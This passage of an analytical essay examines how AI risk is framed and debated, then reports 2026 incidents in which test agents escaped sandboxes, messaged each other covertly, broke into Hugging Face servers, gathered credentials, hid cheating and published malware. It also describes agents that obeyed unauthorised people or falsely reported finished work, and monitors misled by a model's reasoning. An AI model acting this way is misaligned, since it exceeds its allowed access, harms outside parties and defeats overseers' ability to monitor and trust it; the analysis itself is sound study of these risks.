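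Trust in an AI varies with the human qualities people attribute to it. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming found that people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to accept its advice, while those who credited it with feelings were slightly less likely to. The study does not establish that these beliefs caused people to take the advice, because someone who had received good advice before might have concluded that the system was clever.

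Some researchers want to replace words that describe models in human terms. Kambhampati and colleagues object to calling the text a model writes before its answer "reasoning", since that text may not faithfully record how the model reached the answer. They prefer "intermediate computations". Mills and Angell would replace "hallucination" with "mirage", because the user is the one who sees something that isn't there. Substitutes can also mislead. Comparing a model to a library helpfully shows that it depends on what people have written, but obscures its ability to produce new combinations and, when used as an agent, to run commands on a customer's computer.

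There is also a good case for keeping some human words. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the best way to predict certain systems is to treat them as if they had beliefs and goals. An engineer who thinks a coding agent "wants" the tests to pass may correctly expect it to alter the tests instead of repairing the program. The description "it computes the next piece of text" is true but wouldn't help the engineer predict this. Neither the prediction nor the argument from instrumental convergence requires the agent to feel anything, so removing emotional language would not remove the concern about power-seeking.

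The review on anthropomorphism suggests the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy, within limits that people set. The term fits most commercial agents, but it is less suitable for the agent that used the stray password, because the dispute there is about whether the limits held.

New vocabulary may also have less influence than its supporters hope. Heider and Simmel showed people a short film of moving triangles and a circle, and viewers described pursuit, conflict and escape. If people see motives in moving shapes, they will probably see them in an agent that writes fluent English, whatever its seller calls it.

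### Which messages people find compelling

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 short messages about AI risks, three on each of six themes. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people in the United States answered 15 questions each. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times.

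Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those about inequality and mental health did poorly. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. The test does not distinguish between these explanations.

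The method forces people to choose, which most polls do not, but it measures only relative appeal, so the lowest-ranked message might still persuade many people and the top one only a few. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about extinction. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality, lowered the average for the mental health theme, which was otherwise close to the middle. The researchers also did not check whether anyone signed a petition. People in their focus groups cared about jobs, but they rarely connected the subject to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain, which is a problem for campaigners who hope to build a movement on fear of unemployment.

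Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. They take extinction seriously, and hope that concern about jobs and children will create demand for rules that also reduce the risk of extinction. The poor result for extinction messages is a little easier to believe because they share the concern those messages express. But they also chose the messages and were arguing for a strategy that the result supports. The strategy has a weakness, because voters who join a campaign to protect jobs may be satisfied with retraining grants and lose interest in controls on advanced models.

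Events in September 2026 suggest that the wording of a warning may matter less than who gives it and when. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why Coxon's resignation had spread so widely when others had already given much the same warning. Coxon had just left one of the companies he was accusing, and two months earlier agents had broken out of their test environments. A test of anonymous messages in October 2025 could not have measured the effect of either the speaker or the timing.

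### Before and after a talk at Harvard

An hour of argument might change opinions more than a single sentence does. In March 2026 about 180 people attended a Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous surveys from before and after the event, with matched responses for 89 people.

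After the event, 61% of people did not change their estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, and the mean estimate rose by only 6 percentage points. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, which makes the event look more persuasive than it was, because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the median moved up by one range.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
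|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' opinions changed most, as expected for people hearing an argument for the first time. The fall among experts comes from two people and could easily be due to chance.

Several features of the event favoured high estimates. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 without that assumption gave a median of 5%. Some attendees may have raised their estimates to please the speaker, Soares, who also co-authored the study. The study had no comparison group and no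 later survey to check whether the change lasted.

The Harvard result is compatible with the poor performance of extinction messages in the Seismic test. Kestin and Soares measured belief, while Trippenbach and colleagues were looking for messages that would make people act. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines also modestly changed beliefs about extinction. A parent who fears a chatbot can take away a child's phone, but someone convinced by a lecture that AI may kill everyone may have no idea what to do about it.

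### The argument from company interest

Campaigners are not the only people with a reason to choose alarming words. In December 2025 O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, observed that the loudest prophets of superintelligence were the people building it. He argues that by warning of catastrophe they make themselves look indispensable, attract capital and avoid democratic control. The argument has four steps:

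1. Warning that a product is dangerous makes it look powerful.
2. Looking powerful brings a company money and favourable rules.
3. Companies issue their warnings for this reason.
4. People should therefore discount the warnings.

ScheerPost's *The AI Mythos* (2026) contrasts AI companies' warnings about their own products with car marketing, noting that Ford does not launch a truck by boasting about how deadly it will make the roads. It argues that AI companies are selling a story of revolutionary power because a modestly useful product could not justify a trillion-dollar valuation. Emily Bender similarly told the BBC that the warnings belonged to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

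Only some dangers imply that a model is powerful. A model that can break into banks must be good at hacking, and a bank's own security team would pay for that skill. A model that deletes its customer's files is dangerous because it works badly. A model that might resist its owners sounds powerful, but an office manager choosing software has little reason to want it. The first step of the argument therefore works well for warnings about hacking but less well for warnings about loss of control, which critics of extinction talk mostly have in mind.

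The claim about money is plausible but hard to test. O'Sullivan points to the $13 billion that Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which shows that investors expect powerful AI. But promises of profit could have persuaded them without any mention of extinction. In an opinion article, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, the computer scientist Cal Newport suggests that companies may want to look powerful before they sell shares to the public, or to attract engineers who already worry about AI. Both are possible, but a company that sells shares must also tell investors about serious risks, so some warnings may be written more to meet that legal duty than to market the company. An experiment could provide better evidence by having investors value the same company with and without a warning in its prospectus.

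Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, makes much the same charge as Gebru about favourable rules, and adds that rules written by the companies would burden smaller and foreign competitors. This could be true of a licence that only a rich company could afford. It is much less plausible for a ban on training larger models, which would hurt the leading companies most. The industry also spends some of its political money opposing regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues note that several super PACs, American political funds that can spend without limit, aim to elect legislators who are inclined to avoid regulating AI. An industry that wanted fear to produce regulation would have little reason to fund this, though different companies may want different things.

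### Sincerity and evidence

Even if warnings are profitable, the people who issue them may believe them. Newport, like Richards and colleagues, doubts this, arguing that people who really feared extinction would stop building AI. But an executive might believe both that the danger is real and that stopping alone would let someone less careful take the lead. O'Sullivan describes this reasoning and considers it a convenient excuse for speed. It may well be, but people often sincerely believe things that are convenient for them.

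The Washington Times (2026) quotes Coxon as writing, "This is not a marketing stunt", and as saying that executives express more fear in private than in public. Newport reports in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger still works for the company, so his statement is better evidence that he is sincere than that he is independent.

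Other people give the same warnings with less to gain. Bengio is a university professor, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. In 2024 Kokotajlo refused to promise not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. A financial motive explains none of these cases well. But people without a financial interest can still be wrong, and many of those who warn of extinction have read the same books and worked in the same few places, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently.

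The last step of the argument, discounting a warning because the company has a profit motive to issue it, is partly right. A warning is evidence of danger only if a company would be more likely to issue it when the danger is real. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that its maker would certainly warn about a dangerous model. If the maker would warn about a harmless one just as readily, the estimate should stay at 10%. If the maker would warn about only a third of harmless models, the estimate should rise to 25%. A strong profit motive can therefore stop a warning from being evidence of danger, but it is no reason to lower the estimate below 10%, let alone to conclude that there is no danger.

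Reassurances deserve the same skepticism, because they can also serve a company's interests. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, urges the companies to behave like ordinary makers of consumer products, who explain what their tools do and justify what they cost. This might be an improvement, but it could also help the companies sell their products, since a business that wants software to handle its invoices would presumably rather buy a dependable tool than a precursor to superintelligence. Clegg, then at Meta, was also speaking for a company with AI to promote when he dismissed speculation about the distant future. Schneier (2023), in *AI Risks*, saw the debate as partly a contest over power and resources. If so, both sides have interests at stake, and having an interest doesn't show which side is honest.

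### The release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision to restrict a model in April 2026 allows a test of the argument, because outsiders later examined the company's claims. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said the model had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave access to 11 launch partners, such as Apple and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software first.

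Reactions divided quickly. Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute argued that Anthropic was spreading fear, uncertainty and doubt to look like the only company fit to protect the public. Marcus quoted a sceptic in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* who suspected hype because outsiders could not evaluate the model.

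Anthropic did have a commercial interest. It offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay, so the programme also introduced many large companies to an expensive product. There was also a precedent for suspicion, because in 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later without any obvious disaster. But Anthropic gave up immediate sales to everyone outside the programme. It said from the start that it hoped to sell models of this class once it had better safeguards, and it began doing so in June with Claude Fable 5, a timetable that could reflect either sincere caution or a sales strategy.

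Tests of Claude Mythos Preview are more informative than its maker's motives. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. But no one defended the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system.

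In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated finding a flaw from exploiting it, two skills that Anthropic had mentioned together. A model might find a flaw by noticing that a program mishandles very long inputs, then exploit it by working out which input would let an attacker take control. Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. Some early comparisons had shown the two models level, partly because they used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum.

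The gain in finding flaws was harder to establish. Across 21 organisations, the number of severe flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The lead maintainer of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview had found more than earlier tools. Epoch concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, and that its main advantages in finding flaws were probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered.

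Later counts cast doubt on part of that judgement. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* had estimated that 6,202 flaws in open-source software were that severe. If maintainers downgraded all of those at the same rate, about 3,500 would remain. This estimate is rough because the flaws that maintainers have reviewed may not be typical, but it suggests that "thousands" was right and the company's figure was much too high.

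VulnCheck, Garrity's firm, returned to the subject in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). By early November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings and marked only 217 as fixed. Attackers had exploited two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck could attribute to Anthropic. The low number of fixes is a real problem, but it could reflect a shortage of people to check and repair flaws as much as poor findings. The low number of exploited flaws does not show that the danger was imaginary, because attackers would also exploit few flaws if the programme got them repaired before criminals learned of them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly repair in their own products.

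Entman's functions apply to these reports too. The headline *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presents the lack of repairs as the problem, which suggests paying for more maintainers. VulnCheck's own headline puts much of the blame on the findings, which suggests sending fewer, better findings. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge a rival source.

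Dismissing Anthropic's warning because of the profit motive would have meant missing a large advance in exploitation, though the warning did overstate how many flaws were severe. Wiblin publicised the warning in April, and later, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at 50%. The complaint about access that Marcus quoted has held up better than most of the guesses about motive. The institute could test the model because Anthropic let it, and companies that warn about their own products still largely decide who may check those warnings.

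## What an agent's misbehaviour is evidence of

Outsiders could check Anthropic's claims about hacking by testing the model, but nobody can test a superintelligence, so people who disagree about whether humans will lose control of AI look for evidence in how current agents behave. Before July 2026, much of that evidence came from staged experiments, such as simulations reported by Anthropic in which models blackmailed a user to avoid shutdown or secretly changed code. Anthropic called these early warning signs and acknowledged that they were not real incidents. Sceptics could object that researchers had built the situations to bring out bad behaviour, but that objection does not apply to the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody planned.

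### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, using 898 exercises in which an agent had to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. Of the exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may have had no solution.

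Agents that were stuck found a way to leave each other messages, and then a way onto the internet. Of the exercises they discussed in those messages, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but some had read public material about the test and warned the others that the automatic marker would also check how they had found it. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer. They gained control of servers there and copied a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's own marker did not check the method, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

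The agents behaved differently from one another. Some wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised but took part anyway. One hesitated, then continued when another agent sent it the word "GO", as if that agent could give permission. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI could have caught this much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using forbidden messages and internet access, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise what the messages meant. They repaired the affected system and the tests resumed. Agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, and Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the next day the company worked out that its agents were responsible.

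METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, investigated at OpenAI's request. Futrelle (2026) reports in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that the two groups found about 1,200 agents had coordinated through tens of thousands of messages. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their report therefore details one week of a history that began in May.

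### The training pauses

OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer was partial, and it ended at different times for different work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot. Kahn points out that this was the first escape OpenAI had disclosed since announcing stronger controls on 18 August. The company again stopped training its most advanced models, and Condon reports that it expects to do so in future as other problems emerge.

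OpenAI again failed to prevent an escape in September, but it had become better at detecting them. The September escape was much smaller than the July attack. 吴 (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, a report for the Chinese broadcaster CCTV, says that an alarm went off within 15 minutes, that people stepped in three minutes later, and that they ended the run after two and a half hours. In July, the alert came eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

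### A familiar security problem or an early loss of control

Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* set out two readings of these events in September. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, said that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents. He would not predict the future, and he thought that alignment, the problem of making a model behave as people intend, looked much harder than his own work. But if the immediate danger is agents accessing systems they should not, better security may be an easier place to start.

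OpenAI's account gives this reading a good deal of support. The tests ran without the safeguards that customers' agents have. When OpenAI later added the instructions and scaffold from ChatGPT, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. OpenAI also had not turned on its software for monitoring what a model writes as it reasons. OpenAI estimates that this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Anthropic likewise believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended.

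Some security specialists are less comfortable. Defenders developed their methods against human intruders, who have to sleep. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne told Hall that a group of 10,000 coordinated agents would eventually find a way in.

Coxon and Hubinger see the break-ins as early signs of lost control. Coxon told *Wired* that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had helped prompt him to speak out, though he considered the problem broader. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* gives his argument in more detail. He said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers who saw the dangers continued because they expected a rival to move faster, and that private companies should not make that decision alone. Hubinger added that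 Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, and no break-in could confirm it. The stronger part of the case is about the agents' tendencies. Better barriers may contain today's agents, but if training produces agents that treat every barrier as an obstacle, more capable ones will find gaps that their developers don't know about. OpenAI found that both complex cheating and forbidden messages became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. Training had rewarded some of the cheating.

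Some agents also stopped working on their own exercises and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. This is the closest thing to instrumental convergence in the public record, although it served a very narrow purpose. Nolan reports that Redwood described the agents as seeking a high score rather than pursuing a longer-term scheme. An agent that seeks only a score can still do harm after it has one. These agents took over other people's computers because they were unsure that their scores were safe.

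The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident in August that better isolation would not have prevented. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, compared the attack with earlier cases of cheating and wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (quoted in Futrelle). Her remark shows how much the attack surprised her, but nobody has a way to measure how close the attack came to a takeover. The remaining steps might be much harder than the ones the agents took, since a takeover would have to survive a determined human response, and the July attack ended soon after people noticed it.

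Both readings imply mostly the same first steps for companies, which are to seal and monitor their tests, but they differ on whether this will be enough. OpenAI did not choose between the readings and concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

Anthropic at first treated its own incidents mostly as a security matter, but within six weeks it had moved much closer to the other reading. After OpenAI's disclosure, it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The instructions in each run described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built them.

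In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had mostly written that its targets were part of the exercise, and an agent that attacks what it believes is a practice target is following instructions. The newest of the three models involved stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic found this encouraging but warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases.

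By 31 August Anthropic was also blaming two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a task. In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment and disclosed a fourth incident, from January. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, and fifteen real computers installed it. Researchers restarted the model from various points in the record, changing the evidence it saw each time. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model more readily acknowledged that it might cause harm, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

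The researchers also showed pieces of the original evidence, without the preceding history, to separate copies of Mythos 5. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but was less likely to do so during a task that gave it a reason not to.

The encouraging example from July did not hold up either. When researchers restarted the model that had stopped its attack, it continued the attack in most of the new runs. Anthropic now says the original decision to stop may have been luck.

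Claude's behaviour still differed from that of OpenAI's agents in important ways. In each run, one copy of Claude worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. A later search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

Between July and September, Anthropic changed its explanation of why Claude had acted as it did in the first three incidents, although it had learned little more about what Claude had done. A company's first account of an incident is therefore a poor basis for deciding between the two readings, especially when it relies on the model's own description of its reasons. The revisions are somewhat more credible than the original account because they made Anthropic's product look worse.

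### How far one incident should move an estimate

The deeper problem would be that training gives models a tendency to get round restrictions in pursuit of a goal, and that this tendency persists as they become more capable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 20% chance that this problem is real. They also think a serious incident by now would have been 80% likely if the problem is real and 40% likely if it isn't, because careless testing alone could cause one.

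In 100 imaginary worlds, 20 have the deeper problem, and 16 of those have an incident. Of the 80 without the problem, 32 also have an incident. The deeper problem is therefore present in 16 of the 48 worlds with an incident, so seeing an incident should raise its estimated probability from 20% to 33%.

As with a company's warning, how strongly an incident suggests a deeper problem depends on how much more likely the incident is if the problem is real than if it isn't. In this table, only the chance of an incident without the deeper problem changes.

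| Chance of an incident if the problem is real | Chance if it is not | Ratio | Estimate after the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 67% |

Most of the dispute is about this ratio. A security specialist who thinks any capable agent would break out of a badly sealed test, particularly one that told it to hack, would put the ratio near 1 and learn almost nothing from the incident. Someone who thinks a well-aligned agent would have stayed within the exercise would put it much higher. The starting estimate matters too. With a ratio of 2, a person who began at 1% should move only to about 2%, and one who began at 50% should move to 67%.

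The strength of the evidence depends on the details of what the agent did. Reaching the internet is weak evidence that an agent is harmful, since a harmless agent might also use an open connection. Mythos 5 continued as the signs of real harm became clearer, which is stronger evidence.

Several incidents are stronger evidence than one, but by less than their number suggests. Anthropic's cases were not independent of OpenAI's. Both companies train models by rewarding success, both were running hacking tests, and Anthropic searched its records because of what OpenAI had found. If the cases had been independent and had the same ratio of 2, they would have raised the estimate again, from 33% to 50%. Futrelle compares the summer's disclosures to cockroaches, where seeing one usually means there are many more. There were more incidents to find, and Kahn counts dozens that OpenAI has since acknowledged,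 but the number found also depends on how hard people look.

The frequency of misbehaviour is just as easy to misread. Six harmful runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. But when Anthropic recreated the conditions in an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Both figures can be right if few of the original runs combined an impossible task with a way around the restrictions. A forecast would have to estimate how often future agents will face that combination. They could face it fairly often, because people will want to give the best agents problems that nobody has solved.

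### What would separate the readings

The two readings imply different outcomes as companies improve their tests and models. The table's last column gives the evidence up to the September disclosures.

| What to watch | If better practice is enough | If the problem is deeper | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapes after repairs | They become rare | Agents keep finding new gaps | OpenAI disclosed one within five weeks, less serious than July's |
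| Newer models in similar situations | They behave better, even in unfamiliar tests | They improve mainly on tests that resemble their training | Harmful actions fell from about 80% to 30% in Anthropic's recreation |
| Clear signs of real harm | Agents stop | Agents explain the signs away | Mythos 5 needed unambiguous evidence |
| Concealment | Agents do not hide what they do | Agents hide it from people who could stop them | Anthropic found none; 吴 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to cover up cheating |
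| Goals | Agents keep to the assigned task | Agents gather access or resources for later | Claude kept to its task; some of OpenAI's agents did not |

The fall from 80% to 30% is the most encouraging result in the table, but it is hard to interpret. The newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. That conclusion could reflect sound judgement or the same bias that misled Mythos 5. Researchers cannot find out which by letting a model attack a real company, so they need simulations that a model cannot tell from reality. These get harder to build as models improve.

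Companies also now train against these particular failures. OpenAI, for example, is rewarding models for recognising impossible tasks and stopping safely. Better scores on such tasks would be weak evidence that the wider tendency had gone. A much better test would be an unfamiliar situation that outsiders chose after training had finished.

Monitoring could also hide failures. When Anthropic ran one of its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 record, the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated, and it missed the attack. A year without reported incidents could therefore mean either that agents had improved or that nobody had noticed their misbehaviour. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that the world learned of OpenAI's internal failures only because its agents had attacked another company. Records of near misses inside the laboratories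 would help to distinguish the two possibilities.

People who believe in the deeper problem should also say in advance what would change their minds. If they treat bad behaviour as confirmation and good behaviour as a sign that agents are hiding something, the ratio in the earlier example becomes meaningless. Two years of very capable agents stopping at the boundary, in tests designed by their critics, ought to count heavily against this view.

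### Personal assistants and a social network for agents

Agents in conditions closer to everyday use have failed in quite different ways. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes six agents that ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a model to email, messaging and a computer's command line. Four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers spent two weeks sending them requests, some innocent and some meant to cause trouble.

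The agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed private information and reported finishing jobs they had not finished. One was trying to keep a secret and had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the information was gone. Some attempts to mislead the agents failed, including a request for help forging an email.

These agents showed little persistence. People started most of their actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to work independently. Bugs in the software meant to wake them for scheduled tasks may partly explain this. They caused harm by misunderstanding what they were doing or whom they should obey, whereas OpenAI's agents in July caused it by not giving up. More capable models might make fewer such mistakes but become more dangerous through persistence.

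The study shows that such failures are possible, which takes only one clear example. It cannot show how often they happen to ordinary users, because the researchers were trying to break the agents in a laboratory. It gives a good deal of support to Mitchell and colleagues' warnings about agents that people trust too much, but little to fears of an AI takeover.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared early in 2026, may have been a false alarm. Shapira and colleagues report that it had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks. Posts in which agents seemed to found a religion or propose a private language alarmed some readers. But a person sets up each agent, gives it a personality and can tell it what to post. In Shapira and colleagues' study, people had to install the agents' access to Moltbook by hand. The number of registrations doesn't measure how much of the writing people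 composed or dictated, and without that figure the posts are poor evidence of what agents do when left alone.

In the earlier example, a startling post has a ratio close to 1 if a bored person could have told an agent to write it as a joke. The messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged in July were much better evidence, because no one had asked for them, OpenAI had tried to prevent them, and investigators could compare them with what the agents did next.

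### Models that are neither speculative nor on sale

OpenAI built the main model in the Hugging Face attack for research and did not intend to release it. One of Anthropic's incidents also involved an internal research model. These models fit neither category in the usual debate about attention, which contrasts hypothetical superintelligence with products that people already use.

The same is true of another case that OpenAI describes. An internal model working on a public programming contest was told to post its results only to the company's chat system. The contest's rules called for results on a public website, so the model got round its restrictions and posted them there. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed this one day before it admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. Nobody was hurt, and the model was arguably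 following one set of instructions over another, but it still bypassed a barrier that its developers had put there on purpose.

Models under development therefore form a third category. They exist and can do harm, so they are not speculative, but customers have not used them and cannot complain about them. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". The public can rarely check such a statement, because it sees a model only after further training and added safeguards.

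The boundary is not always clear. Anthropic calls the models in its incidents "production models", and some versions of them reached customers, but during the incidents they were running without the usual safeguards. A model can also move from one category to another in a day. The distinction still matters, because a failure without safeguards is strong evidence of what training has produced but much weaker evidence of the danger to someone who uses the finished product. Someone who judges progress towards superintelligence only by what companies sell will tend to be months out of date and may miss the most serious failures.

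### From marketing stunt to warning shot

The first reactions to the July attack were mixed. Two days after OpenAI's admission, Willison (2026) linked to a commentary that asked whether this was the first known runaway agent or a very bad marketing stunt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* said that few people seemed ready to accept what the attack implied. The article disclosed that its writer's fiancé worked at Anthropic.

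People inside the industry reacted faster. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and both companies soon endorsed it.

The marketing theory became much harder to defend on 26 August, when OpenAI published its full account and METR and Redwood published theirs. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", and the details were embarrassing for a company that wanted to look competent. Platformer describes people sharing their astonishment in messages within hours of the METR report, followed by debate about whether lawmakers should work faster on ways to pace AI development.

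Coxon resigned less than two weeks later. His announcement drew more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg compares it with similar announcements by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 (6.1 million views), and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 (about 1 million). Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause development. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested.

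People also listened for reasons other than the incidents. Lichtenberg points out that most Americans had turned against new data centres earlier in the year, so the warning reached an audience that already distrusted the industry. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whether or not the evidence has improved. A cascade can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to think him more reliable than Sharma, who gave much the same warning seven months earlier.

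The September polls already showed a shift in opinion, but some informed sceptics did not change their minds. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) supports international cooperation on AI security but expects people who misuse AI to be a greater danger than AI acting alone. He argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. The July attack counts somewhat against that argument, since several agents recognised that they were probably doing something wrong and carried on. It does not refute his view of misuse, because the same skills would be at least as dangerous in an agent whose owner wanted it to attack hospitals. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to have comparable skills soon.

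The company heads also changed their public position. Altman said it was a good time to slow down, and Amodei called for cooperation between companies and countries on the pace of development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, rather than each company deciding for itself. Trump still opposed a slowdown, and Condon quotes him saying in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

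## What lawmakers choose to regulate

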